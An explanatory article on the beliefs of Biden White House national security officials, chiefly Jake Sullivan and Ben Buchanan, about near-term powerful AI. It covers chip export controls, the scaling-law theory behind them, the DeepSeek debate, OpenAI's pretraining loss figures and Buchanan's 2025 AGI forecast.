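# What the Biden White House national security team believed about near-term powerful AI, 2023–2025

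## The people, offices and documents

Between 2023 and January 2025, several senior officials in President Joe Biden's White House came to treat very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) as something that might arrive within a few years. The best known are Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, and Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI. While they were in office, the administration restricted exports of advanced chips, told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt the newest AI models, and offered federal land for data centers. Supporters and critics have since argued about what these officials believed and how far that belief drove the measures. Much of that argument depends on who held which post, what each official could decide, and how binding each document was.

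### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. Buchanan uses that definition, although he dislikes the term. "Powerful AI" is a looser term for AI capable enough to transform the economy and national security, which a system could do without being AGI. Some speakers call this "transformative AI".

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that qualifies one year usually no longer does the next. On a White House press call in October 2024, officials used "frontier AI" to mean the capabilities that had come from large language models and the transformer, the neural network design on which those models are built.

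Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run a model. Developers count it in operations (single additions or multiplications) or, more loosely, in chips. Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that set how heavily each step of a calculation counts toward the result. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model without paying to train it, so a government might want to control exports of weights, as it does exports of machinery.

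### Who could decide what

Congress created the National Security Council (NSC) in 1947 to bring the president and the heads of the main departments together on foreign and military policy. The president chairs it. The name also covers a White House staff who draft papers, call meetings and follow up with agencies to get results. People usually mean this staff when they say someone "worked at the NSC". In *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering government jobs, Horizon describes the council as the president's in-house body for national security policy, but warns that power in the White House is partly informal and can shift quickly.

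The national security advisor runs that staff. His formal title is assistant to the president for national security affairs. A former Trump White House official told the newsletter Statecraft that "assistant" is the highest of three White House ranks, above deputy assistant and special assistant. The advisor needs no Senate confirmation, commands no troops and issues no regulations. Presidents sign orders and memoranda, and departments write rules. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives authority over export controls to the president and directs him to use it mainly through the Commerce Department, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress.

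A special adviser for AI has even less formal power. Buchanan's job, according to his Berkman Klein Center biography, *Ben Buchanan*, was to coordinate the administration's actions on AI, which meant getting agencies he didn't run to act. He told ChinaTalk, in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, that he had once imagined that someone, maybe the president, makes a decision and then it all happens. Instead he found the interagency process, in which every department with a stake argues over a proposal before the White House settles it. He recalled making a point in one meeting and being told that Professor Buchanan had worked out the theory, but that the people in the room were dealing with practice.

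Buchanan calls his own view on chip controls "maximalist", and the administration issued milder controls than he wanted. He accepts that Sullivan had to balance concerns that a specialist could ignore. The cautious passages of a policy, like the bold ones, are therefore an imperfect guide to what any one official believed.

Neither man could simply tell an AI company what to build. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which the administration set up to test advanced models, relied on voluntary agreements with their makers.

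### The officials

Jake Sullivan was national security advisor throughout Biden's term, from January 2021 to January 2025. He had also been Biden's national security advisor during the vice presidency and had run policy planning at the State Department, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Jake Sullivan*. He was a foreign policy generalist, and the technical case for acting on AI came to him from lower-ranking specialists.

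Jason Matheny hired at least one of them. Matheny had directed IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, and then founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *Former IARPA Head Lands Three New White House Tech Roles* lists the posts he held simultaneously in the White House: deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, NSC coordinator for technology and national security, and a deputy director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science office. He left in June 2022 and by July was running the RAND Corporation, a research organization, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) on file with Congress. The first big chip controls and ChatGPT both came after he left.

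Matheny hired Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who wrote about hacking and AI. Buchanan arrived in 2021 and became the NSC's director for technology and national security, which CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) lists as his last post before special adviser. He was special adviser from June 2023 until January 2025, according to Legal Tech News' *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security* (2025). By his own account, in one of his later White House roles he worked with the chief of staff's office and the domestic policy side, where he had more control and helped bring probably more than a thousand people into government in 2023 and 2024. "National security team" is therefore a slightly loose description of him in those years.

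Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, oversaw national AI policy, according to Tech Policy Press' *Bruce Reed*. In January 2024 he convened the White House AI Council, made up of top officials from across the government, to review what agencies had done under Biden's October 2023 AI order, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). Buchanan names Sullivan, Reed and Biden as the people who gave the AI work political cover.

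Tarun Chhabra coordinated strategy for technology competition with China from 2021 to 2025. He led policy on export controls, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. He rose to deputy assistant to the president and NSC coordinator for technology, a post Matheny held before him. He now heads national security policy at the AI company Anthropic, according to USCC's *Tarun Chhabra* (2026), a note for a congressional commission on China.

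Three others did much of the detailed work. Saif Khan, who has degrees in physics and law, was an NSC director and also served as counselor to the secretary of commerce and her principal adviser on AI, according to IFP's *Saif Khan*. His work in both offices mattered because Commerce writes the export rules. Chris McGuire, a career official, was the NSC's deputy senior director for technology and national security from 2022 to 2024, and CFR's *Chris McGuire* credits him with crafting the administration's chip export controls. Tantum (Teddy) Collins spent five years at Google DeepMind before joining OSTP, and later handled AI at the NSC as a director, according to Penguin Random House's *Tantum Collins*. He probably joined the NSC after the 2023–24 academic year, since an older biography, GovAI's *Tantum Collins*, places him at Harvard for that year and mentions OSTP but not the NSC.

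Buchanan says that he, Chhabra, McGuire, Khan and Collins were the small group who came to the White House in 2021 already convinced that computing power would matter enormously for AI. Matheny, Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan had all worked at CSET.

The administration's links to CSET have drawn criticism. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that CSET received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he worked in the White House, and the government reimbursed it, as federal law allows. Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2024 that AI companies were using such arrangements to shape policy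 from the inside. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and the senior White House staff. The article acknowledges that donors often back people who already agree with them. The dates fit that explanation fairly well in Buchanan's case, since he made the argument for computing power in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020, before Anthropic existed. But Open Philanthropy was already funding his employer by then, so the dates don't establish whether its money influenced him.

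### Orders, memoranda and rules

An executive order is a signed instruction from the president to the executive branch. It has the force of law when the Constitution or a statute gives the president the power he is using, and a statute can allow it to apply to private companies. The next president can revoke it with a signature, as Donald Trump did with Biden's October 2023 order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. According to Klare (2026), *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Trump also signed an order that month telling senior officials to end Biden's measures for regulating advanced models.

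A national security memorandum is also a presidential instruction, but the president addresses it to defense, intelligence and diplomatic agencies and can keep part of it secret. Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI ("the Memorandum") had a classified annex, mainly about threats from adversaries. A president can use such a memorandum to order the Pentagon to adopt new models, but it gives him no new power over the companies that make them.

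Biden's Memorandum was easy to cancel. Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, pointed out that Trump could rescind it on his first day, though Trump took more than sixteen months. He signed a replacement on June 5, 2026, according to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), cancels Biden's in a single sentence. In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House called Biden's Memorandum "an outdated document".

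An interim final rule is a regulation. An agency normally proposes a rule and collects public comments before issuing a final version, but an interim final rule takes effect first and the agency collects comments later. The rule binds private companies, which face civil or criminal penalties if they break an export rule. A new administration has to go through its own rulemaking to remove it.

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the diffusion rule) set controls on exports of AI chips and some model weights worldwide. Biden's Commerce Department published it on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office, and gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it. On May 13 Commerce, now under Trump, announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and meant to rescind it. A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the rule was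 still legally in effect, because Commerce had not taken the steps to repeal it. By then Commerce had also drafted a new rule on global access to AI chips and sent it to other agencies, but it withdrew that draft on March 13, 2026 (Freifeld 2026, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*).

Commerce formally repealed Biden's rule that November, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). It did so through another interim final rule, which took effect on November 19 and restored some earlier license requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Biden's rule had remained in the regulations for 22 months, and Commerce had not enforced it for the last 18.

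### The main events

- October 7, 2022: The Commerce Department restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making chips.
- November 30, 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- June 2023: Buchanan becomes White House special adviser for AI.
- October 30, 2023: Biden signs his executive order on AI, which also directs officials to prepare a national security memorandum.
- October 24, 2024: The White House publishes the Memorandum, and Sullivan presents it in a speech at the National Defense University.
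- January 13, 2025: The diffusion rule takes effect, two days before its formal publication.
- January 14, 2025: Biden signs an executive order on building AI data centers on federal land.
- January 20, 2025: Biden leaves office.

The chip controls came almost eight weeks before ChatGPT, and Buchanan is proud that some of the biggest steps preceded the public excitement. This timing is good evidence that he and his colleagues took AI seriously early, but much weaker evidence that they expected AGI soon. Buchanan says the public case for the controls rested on uses such as nuclear weapons and code-breaking, and that it holds up without any assumption about AGI. He was also speaking in late 2025, looking back on hypotheses he felt had come true, so what officials said at the time is a better guide to what they expected.

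It also matters whether a statement is a forecast, a planning assumption or a public warning. A forecast is a claim that something will probably happen by a given time. A planning assumption is a possibility that policy must be ready for, even if it is not the most likely outcome. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, described this sort of planning when he said that the government had to prepare for "the entire spectrum of possibilities" of where AI might be in 2025, 2027, 2030 and beyond. A public warning is meant to make other people take a danger seriously, and the official who gives it may privately think the danger more or less likely than the warning suggests. People who quote the Biden officials often fail to distinguish the three, which makes it hard to tell whether the officials forecast powerful AI within a few years, planned for it as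 one possibility among several, or staked policy on it, so that the policy would make little sense if powerful AI failed to arrive.

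## The theory that computing power drives AI

The small group that came to the White House in 2021 believed that computing power drives AI progress. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he became convinced of this between 2018 and 2020, as researchers worked out the scaling laws, which describe the measured fall in a model's prediction error as compute, data and model size grow. He admits that in 2021 he couldn't prove the theory to anyone. His best technical evidence was a January 2020 paper that he credits to Dario Amodei and the team that later founded Anthropic. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research at OpenAI, with guidance from Amodei.

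### The scaling law

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Researchers score the model by its loss. For each token in text that the model never saw in training, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, then average the results. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

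Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that become a model's weights. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For a developer who has plenty of data and picks the best model size for the budget, they found that loss follows a power law in compute:

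L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant of about 310 million petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is a quadrillion operations a second, kept up for a whole day. Putting numbers into the formula gives:

| Training compute (petaflop-days) | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.66 | 7% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9% |
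| 100 | 2.11 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 26% |

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts 11% from what remains. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. (The last two rows go far beyond any model in the paper, and the constant depends on how one chops text into tokens, so only the ratios mean much.)

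People were impressed by how regular these returns were, even though they look poor on the face of it. The relation held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it weakening at the top of that range. Within reasonable limits, it hardly mattered whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide. A company could therefore fit the curve to cheap training runs and estimate fairly well what an expensive one would achieve before paying for it.

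Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the curve must flatten out before loss reaches zero, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Later treatments include this limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, adds a constant floor to the formula and treats the law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ from one setting to another. If there is a floor, the 11% applies only to the part of the loss above it. Researchers have also revised the advice on how to allocate a compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into larger models and relatively little into more data. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) covers this advice alongside the later "Chinchilla" laws and the attempts to reconcile the two.

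The law predicts loss, and its formula has no term for time or for what a model can do. Anyone who wants to use it to date AGI has to guess how fast compute will grow and how low the loss must go before a system counts as AGI. The second guess is especially shaky. When OpenAI published years of its own loss figures in November 2026, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

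### From a curve to a policy

In the summer of 2020, Buchanan published "The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong" in *Foreign Affairs*. He summarized its argument as a call for Americans to stop focusing on data and start focusing on computing power. That May, OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model far larger than any in the Kaplan paper. Buchanan took it as confirmation that a developer could make a big investment in this technology and get a more capable machine. He told ChinaTalk that this was enough to convince him and the others who were heading to the Biden administration.

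Put together from his interviews, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Loss falls as compute grows.
2. Lower loss brings new abilities.
3. Developers will keep getting more compute.
4. At the frontier, nothing else substitutes for compute.
5. So whoever controls advanced chips can shape who reaches the frontier.

The scaling paper supports only the first step. Buchanan uses GPT-3 as evidence that lower loss brings new abilities, which was decent evidence but came from a single model. In principle, loss could fall smoothly while abilities stall or improve in sudden jumps. In 2020 a reasonable person could have seen GPT-3 as just an expensive way to generate plausible text.

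Whether compute keeps growing depends on money, factories and electricity. If each 11% improvement costs ten times as much as the last, investors may give up. If they don't, only a few very rich companies will be able to keep competing. In The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), an interview he gave weeks after leaving government, Buchanan said that scaling laws push the industry toward big companies, a tendency he says the administration tried to resist. The need for scale makes export controls easier to design, though, because the huge stocks of advanced chips required to reach the frontier are hard to hide.

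The claim that nothing substitutes for compute has the least support. Kaplan and colleagues stated explicitly that compute delivers its full effect only when data and model size grow along with it. They also mostly compared models of one type, the transformer, trained in broadly similar ways. A better training method or a cleaner dataset could move the whole curve down, and the 2020 formula does not predict how often such improvements will occur or how large they will be.

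Even if compute was only one of several things that mattered, it might still have been the one worth controlling, because a government can stop chips at a border much more easily than it can stop ideas. Buchanan told The Ezra Klein Show that at the right San Francisco house party, people from the AI companies won't share the model but will talk to some degree about their techniques, which he said have tremendous value. He described the export controls as a choke point that could slow China while leaving the United States room to build a lead. Ideally, he thought, the United States would use that lead for safety and coordination, possibly including coordination with China.

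### How the theory became policy

The group had to persuade people who were busy with COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Buchanan says that Sullivan heard them out and gave them "a lot of rope" at a time when few people cared about AI. Sullivan told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that demonstrations of AI systems, going back to early in his time as national security advisor, "definitely made an impression on me". He said he could follow a description of what a language model does, but watching one do it had a different kind of impact. Sullivan seems to have been persuaded at least partly by these demonstrations, so he could have accepted that AI was important without accepting the specialists' argument about exponential growth.

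Matheny, who had hired Buchanan, asked how many other technologies might work the same way and whether the White House could do this for ten more. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that they later did something similar with biology equipment, but that he knows of no other opportunity as big as AI chips and the machines that make them.

In a September 2022 speech, Sullivan set the goal of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. Under that goal, the arrival of newer chips is no reason to loosen limits on older ones, as it would be if the government wanted only to stay a fixed distance ahead. But the speech gave no forecast, and Sullivan could want a lead in chips without having a date for AGI in mind.

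The Commerce Department issued the controls three weeks later. They covered two things: advanced AI chips, and the equipment that China would need to make its own. They did not cover model weights. An American company could still publish a trained model on the internet, and anyone in China could download it. This omission fits the theory fairly well. A downloaded model is a copy of what someone else has already achieved, whereas training the next one takes chips. (Whether the controls rested on a belief in AGI is a separate dispute.)

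The controls also had gaps, several of which Buchanan now regrets. For chips, the administration used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. For chipmaking equipment, it negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments instead. Buchanan says the more aggressive option was a near-blanket ban under the same rule. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, told him that exports of chipmaking equipment had doubled after the controls began, and that Commerce could list one Chinese factory and leave out the one across the street. Buchanan says he would also have restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to AI chips, earlier than the administration did. He would also have started in 2022 with the limit the government adopted in 2023, which was based on a chip's performance relative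 to its area.

Buchanan says the best objection to the chip controls was one he never heard from opponents: that the government couldn't enforce them, because the bureau in charge was chronically short of money and Chinese buyers would work through subsidiaries. He rejects that conclusion but concedes that there are "real questions" about enforcement. He is right to concede this, because his argument depends on a claim about who controls chips, and a rule that buyers can evade through a subsidiary gives much less control than its text suggests.

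OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By Buchanan's account, it did little to change the theory, because the group had settled on that two years before. But officials who had needed persuading could now try a capable language model for themselves, and in 2023 an article by the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose reached another group with no technical background.

In early 2025, Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, pointed out on The Ezra Klein Show that Nvidia's stock had risen about tenfold since the first chip export controls, which the company disliked. The team had been right about the growth of computing power. The rise in Nvidia's share price suggests that investors were not put off by paying ten times as much for the next generation of models, but it doesn't show how capable those models will be.

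### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave critics their best case that something could substitute for compute. It released a model called V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem in steps before answering, in January 2025. Klein told Buchanan that DeepSeek's system seemed to compete with the leading American models after training on much less compute, for much less money. Nvidia's shares fell. According to Klein, Lina Khan, who had chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, argued in the *New York Times* that the episode undermined the American model of AI development. If a company under export controls could do this, perhaps both the giant data centers and the controls had been unnecessary.

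Buchanan replied on The Ezra Klein Show that the White House had been watching DeepSeek since about November 2023, when it released its first coding system. He thinks V3 deserved more attention than it got, because it showed strong progress in efficiency. R1 surprised him less because it extended V3 into a reasoning system, a step nobody would expect to take a lot of computing power. DeepSeek did have chips, he said, some bought legally and others apparently smuggled. He recalled its chief executive saying that the company's biggest obstacle was getting advanced chips, ahead of money or talent.

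He then distinguished between the frontier, which he said would take enormous amounts of computation and energy for the foreseeable future, and the slower spread of the same abilities behind it, as algorithms improve and each task needs fewer chips. American companies look for the same efficiencies as DeepSeek, and if everyone gets more out of each chip, whoever has the most chips still has the advantage. He wanted to "tighten the screws".

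Buchanan's reply is good, but it narrows his claim. Efficiency clearly does substitute for compute when the aim is to match an existing model. Buchanan defends only the claim that efficiency doesn't let a company with few chips get and stay ahead of one with many. DeepSeek's results are compatible with that claim, but it would be hard to reconcile with a Chinese developer leading the frontier for a year or two on a fraction of the chips. The chief executive's complaint also supports Buchanan less than he suggests, since a company can be desperate for chips and still get impressive results without them.

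Under the narrower claim, chip controls can delay a country from gaining a fixed ability, such as finding ways into a power company's computers, but can't prevent it if the compute needed for it falls every year. Buchanan more or less accepts this. He told ChinaTalk that the best defense of the policy is that it gains time, and that a country gets "zero points" if it doesn't use that time.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimated how fast the compute required for a given result falls. It trained models using combinations of the publicly known training recipe and the public dataset of each year from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over those six years, better data made training about 12 times more compute-efficient, and better models about 3.7 times. If the two multiply, a developer in 2025 needed roughly one forty-fourth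 as much compute as in 2019 for the same result. The largest experiment used only about a ninth of a petaflop-day, so the factors may well be different at the frontier.

The result is somewhat ironic because Buchanan had told his readers in 2020 to stop focusing on data. But the gains came from broader scraping and better filtering of text, not from having the most text, so advice to worry less about who has the most data could still be right. A theory centered on compute still has to account for a 12-fold gain that came from choosing what to train on, and border controls can't stop either better data selection or a better recipe.

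### What OpenAI's loss figures imply

For years, outsiders could only guess how loss was changing in the leading companies' models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, reports loss measurements for the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. The measurements cover pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In later stages, called post-training, developers teach the model to solve problems and follow instructions, largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

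*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, analyzes the figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. From 2022 until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After that it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The sample of code is small, and OpenAI changed the way it divides text into tokens partway through the series. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but allows that it's possible.

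Steady growth in compute would not produce a bend like that. Under the 2020 formula, if compute grows by the same factor each year, loss falls by the same percentage each year, so the yearly drop slowly shrinks. For compute alone to make the drop seven times steeper, its growth would have to compound seven times as fast. A company that had been doubling its training compute every year would have to start multiplying it by more than a hundred every year. So either OpenAI got much better at turning compute into lower loss, or it had been using much less compute for pretraining than it could have, or both.

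In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud. According to gw, the company then applied two years of accumulated research and caught up using computing power it already had. On this account, much of the rapid progress came from working through a backlog, and progress could slow to its old pace or something nearer to it. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but considers it the leading explanation. It fits the timing of the acceleration and doesn't require a new law of progress.

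It also counts against the view that chips alone determine progress in AI. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Export controls weren't holding OpenAI back. If gw is right, OpenAI had the computing power but couldn't make good use of it, which means that a lead in chips can bring little benefit for years while engineers work out how to use them.

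OpenAI's models got much better in those years anyway. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that at constant pretraining loss, models with published weights improve about half as fast as the best such models do overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to the leading companies' closed models.

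Lower pretraining loss brings new abilities, but models have also gained a great deal of ability in other ways. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, helped make loss a famous measure. He writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterward. Buchanan may have been right about the relation between compute and loss when he said in late 2025 that the scaling laws had held for five years. But by OpenAI's figures, that relation was not the main reason its models had improved since GPT-4.

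The theory still holds in a looser form, because the other way of improving models also requires chips. Reinforcement learning takes compute, and a reasoning model uses more of it each time it works through a problem, so whoever has more chips can do more of both. But the theory loses the precision that made the 2020 paper so persuasive. The paper's formula describes pretraining, so it can't be used to calculate how far a given shortage of chips will set back a rival that is improving its models in other ways.

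According to Lorica, Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of better training methods, perhaps as early as 2027. That would both hurt and help a policy built on chips. Better methods can leak, and they let a rival catch up with less compute. But if AI systems are doing the research, they need chips to run, so a country with more chips can run more of these systems.

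## Ben Buchanan's forecast

The scaling laws contain no dates, so anyone predicting when very powerful AI would arrive had to go beyond them. Buchanan did so on March 4, 2025, six weeks after he left the White House, in "The Government Knows AGI is Coming", an episode of The Ezra Klein Show. Klein recalled that many Biden officials had phoned him around that time to describe their great work, but that Buchanan, when he phoned, had seemed to want to warn people. Klein asked him what was coming.

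Buchanan said he expected "extraordinarily capable AI systems". He thought the term AGI would fit them "in the next couple of years", quite likely while Donald Trump was president. Trump's term ends in January 2029, a little under four years after Buchanan spoke.

Klein then asked what the systems would be capable of. Buchanan gave the standard definition of AGI and said "I don't know that we'll quite see that in the next four years", but he did expect "something like that". He said it would have remarkable breadth, and also enough depth to sometimes outperform people in almost any intellectual field. Klein rephrased this as systems that can replace human beings in cognitively demanding jobs. Buchanan replied, "Yeah, or key parts" of those jobs.

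Buchanan's two answers don't quite match. He first said that the term AGI would fit within a couple of years, then that he wasn't sure AGI would arrive within four. The second answer deserves more weight, because people often start an interview with a big claim and narrow it when asked to define their terms. On that reading, Buchanan thought something close to AGI would probably exist by January 2029, and he left open whether AGI itself would. He gave no percentage.

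Buchanan had a reason to exaggerate this forecast because he made it to warn people. But he softened it when Klein asked for detail, which makes exaggeration somewhat less likely.

The forecast is hard to check because "something like" AGI could mean AI that can do key parts of some demanding jobs or, much more boldly, AI that can outdo people at some tasks in almost every field. The first kind arguably existed already. Klein told Buchanan that he had asked Deep Research, an OpenAI product that writes research reports, about the tension between Madison's constitution and today's nationalized parties. Within minutes it produced a report he rated at least as good as the median of what his research teams could do in days.

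He also thought AI might remain unable to do some mental work for a long time. At the end of the interview he recommended George Saunders's book on Russian short stories and said he hoped only people could interpret fiction, though he wasn't sure of it.

### The title and the introduction

| | What arrives | When | How sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Episode title | AGI | No date | "Knows" |
| Klein's introduction | AI that can do basically anything a person does at a computer, better than most people | Two to three years | "I think they're right" |
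| Buchanan's first answer | Extraordinarily capable systems that the term AGI will fit | The next couple of years, during Trump's presidency | "Quite likely" |
| Buchanan after defining AGI | "Something like" AGI | The next four years or so | "I do think" |

Klein said in his introduction that one person after another, from AI companies and from government, had been telling him that AGI was about to arrive. They used to expect it in five to fifteen years, and now they expected it in two or three. He and Buchanan hardly differ on the timing. They differ on what will arrive. Klein described a machine that does office work better than most people. The written description of the episode defines AGI as AI that can "beat humans at almost any cognitive task", whereas under Buchanan's definition it only has to be able to do those tasks, and he doubted that even this would quite happen in four years.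 (The same description is more careful further down, where Buchanan expects "AGI — or something like AGI".)

The title has no such qualification. It also turns a former adviser's "I think" into something that the government knows.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, agreed that AGI will matter enormously when it comes, but objected that Klein had declared it imminent "with too much certainty". The objection is fair to Klein's introduction but weaker when applied to Buchanan. In Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, a former employee of Klein's summarized Buchanan's view more accurately, writing that he thinks transformative AI will probably arrive before the end of the decade. That is about right, though it allows slightly more time than Buchanan did.

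AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites the episode, alongside a Trump order, to support its claim that both administrations set out to push American companies ahead in a "race to AGI". Buchanan defended American leadership in AI, but it was Klein who described getting to AGI before China as the controlling aim of policy. In his answer, Buchanan referred to "AGI or transformative AI" and spoke of continuing to lead.

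### The trend lines

Buchanan knew that many people dismiss this kind of talk as corporate hype, but said that in the White House, where he was "decidedly not in a corporate position", he had seen "trend lines that looked very clear". He didn't say which trend lines, but he probably meant the scaling laws, since he told Klein in the same interview that DeepSeek had not broken them. Later he said that one can "draw the lines on the graph" and conclude that a transformative technology is coming pretty soon, without having a detailed plan for 2027 or 2028.

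Hacking, his specialty, is an example of such a line. He told ChinaTalk about a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in Las Vegas in 2016 to test whether machines could play capture the flag, a game in which hackers attack and defend computers. His verdict was "Eh, kind of", since the machines could play one another but were nowhere near the best humans. In 2023 he pushed for a new contest, this time with machine learning systems, and DARPA ran it in 2024 and 2025. By late 2025 Google's Big Sleep system had found significant, previously unknown software flaws. Buchanan thought the direction was clear, though people could still "debate the timelines and the pace", and he said there was a long way to go.

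This is good evidence that machines are getting better at hacking. But neither it nor the scaling laws can be used to predict when AGI will arrive, because there is no agreed definition of AGI. Buchanan partly avoided this problem by predicting "something like" AGI, which made his forecast easier to defend but less informative.

Buchanan's position outside industry helps his credibility, though less than he implied. No AI company was paying him to promote its products while he was in government, but the companies built the systems he was watching and were also telling officials to expect powerful AI soon. The White House had some evidence that outsiders lacked, because Biden's October 2023 order required the top companies to share their safety test results. Buchanan cited none of those results to Klein. His examples of AI already helping science were all public: an AI "co-scientist" from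 Google, a biological design model from Nvidia and the Arc Institute, and work by a group called FutureHouse.

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that for basically his whole time in the White House, officials could not use the models on government computers, even unclassified ones. He may have known classified information that he couldn't mention. But a well-informed outsider could have had the reasons he gave in early 2025, so they don't support the title's suggestion that the government knew something the public did not.

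Buchanan was firmer in predicting that powerful AI would not arrive while Biden was in office. When Klein pressed him on how little the White House had worked out about lost jobs, he said the team had been "building a foundation" for something that would come after its time in office, and that the next team would have to deal with it. This forecast was correct by his standard, since nothing he would have called AGI existed in January 2025.

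This partly reflects hindsight, however. Until July 2024 Biden was running for a second term, which would have lasted until January 2029 and covered the years in which Buchanan expected these systems. For much of 2023 and 2024, he and his colleagues therefore had reason to think they might face the problem themselves. He partly acknowledged this when he said that the AI Safety Institute was supposed to prepare the new team "whether it was us or someone else".

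### Who "the government" is

Readers quickly noticed the problem with the interview's title, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. In a LessWrong forum discussion of the same name, one commenter pointed out that the interview was about the previous administration, and that Trump's people were deliberately breaking with it. Another wrote that "the government" is too large and diffuse to know anything much more complicated than a few headlines. That commenter was certain that some people and teams inside it understood AI, and that others wouldn't know where to begin. This seems about right, and Buchanan's own wording helps show whom he could speak for.

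Buchanan said "I think" when he gave dates, and "we" when he talked about tracking how fast the systems were improving or getting the country ready for them. So it's reasonable to infer that the White House staff who worked on AI expected very powerful AI to arrive after they left. They may not all have thought it quite likely by January 2029, since people who agree completely that computing power drives AI can still disagree by ten years about when AGI will arrive.

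Buchanan told Klein that his job existed because Biden had said, in public and in private, that the government could not move at its typical pace on AI. Wanting faster work does not imply that Biden had a date in mind. Biden also got some of his understanding of AI from Buchanan, who told ChinaTalk that his comparative advantage was explaining the subject to the president, Sullivan and Reed. If Biden's views resemble Buchanan's, that is weak evidence that Buchanan was right, because Biden may have gotten those views from him.

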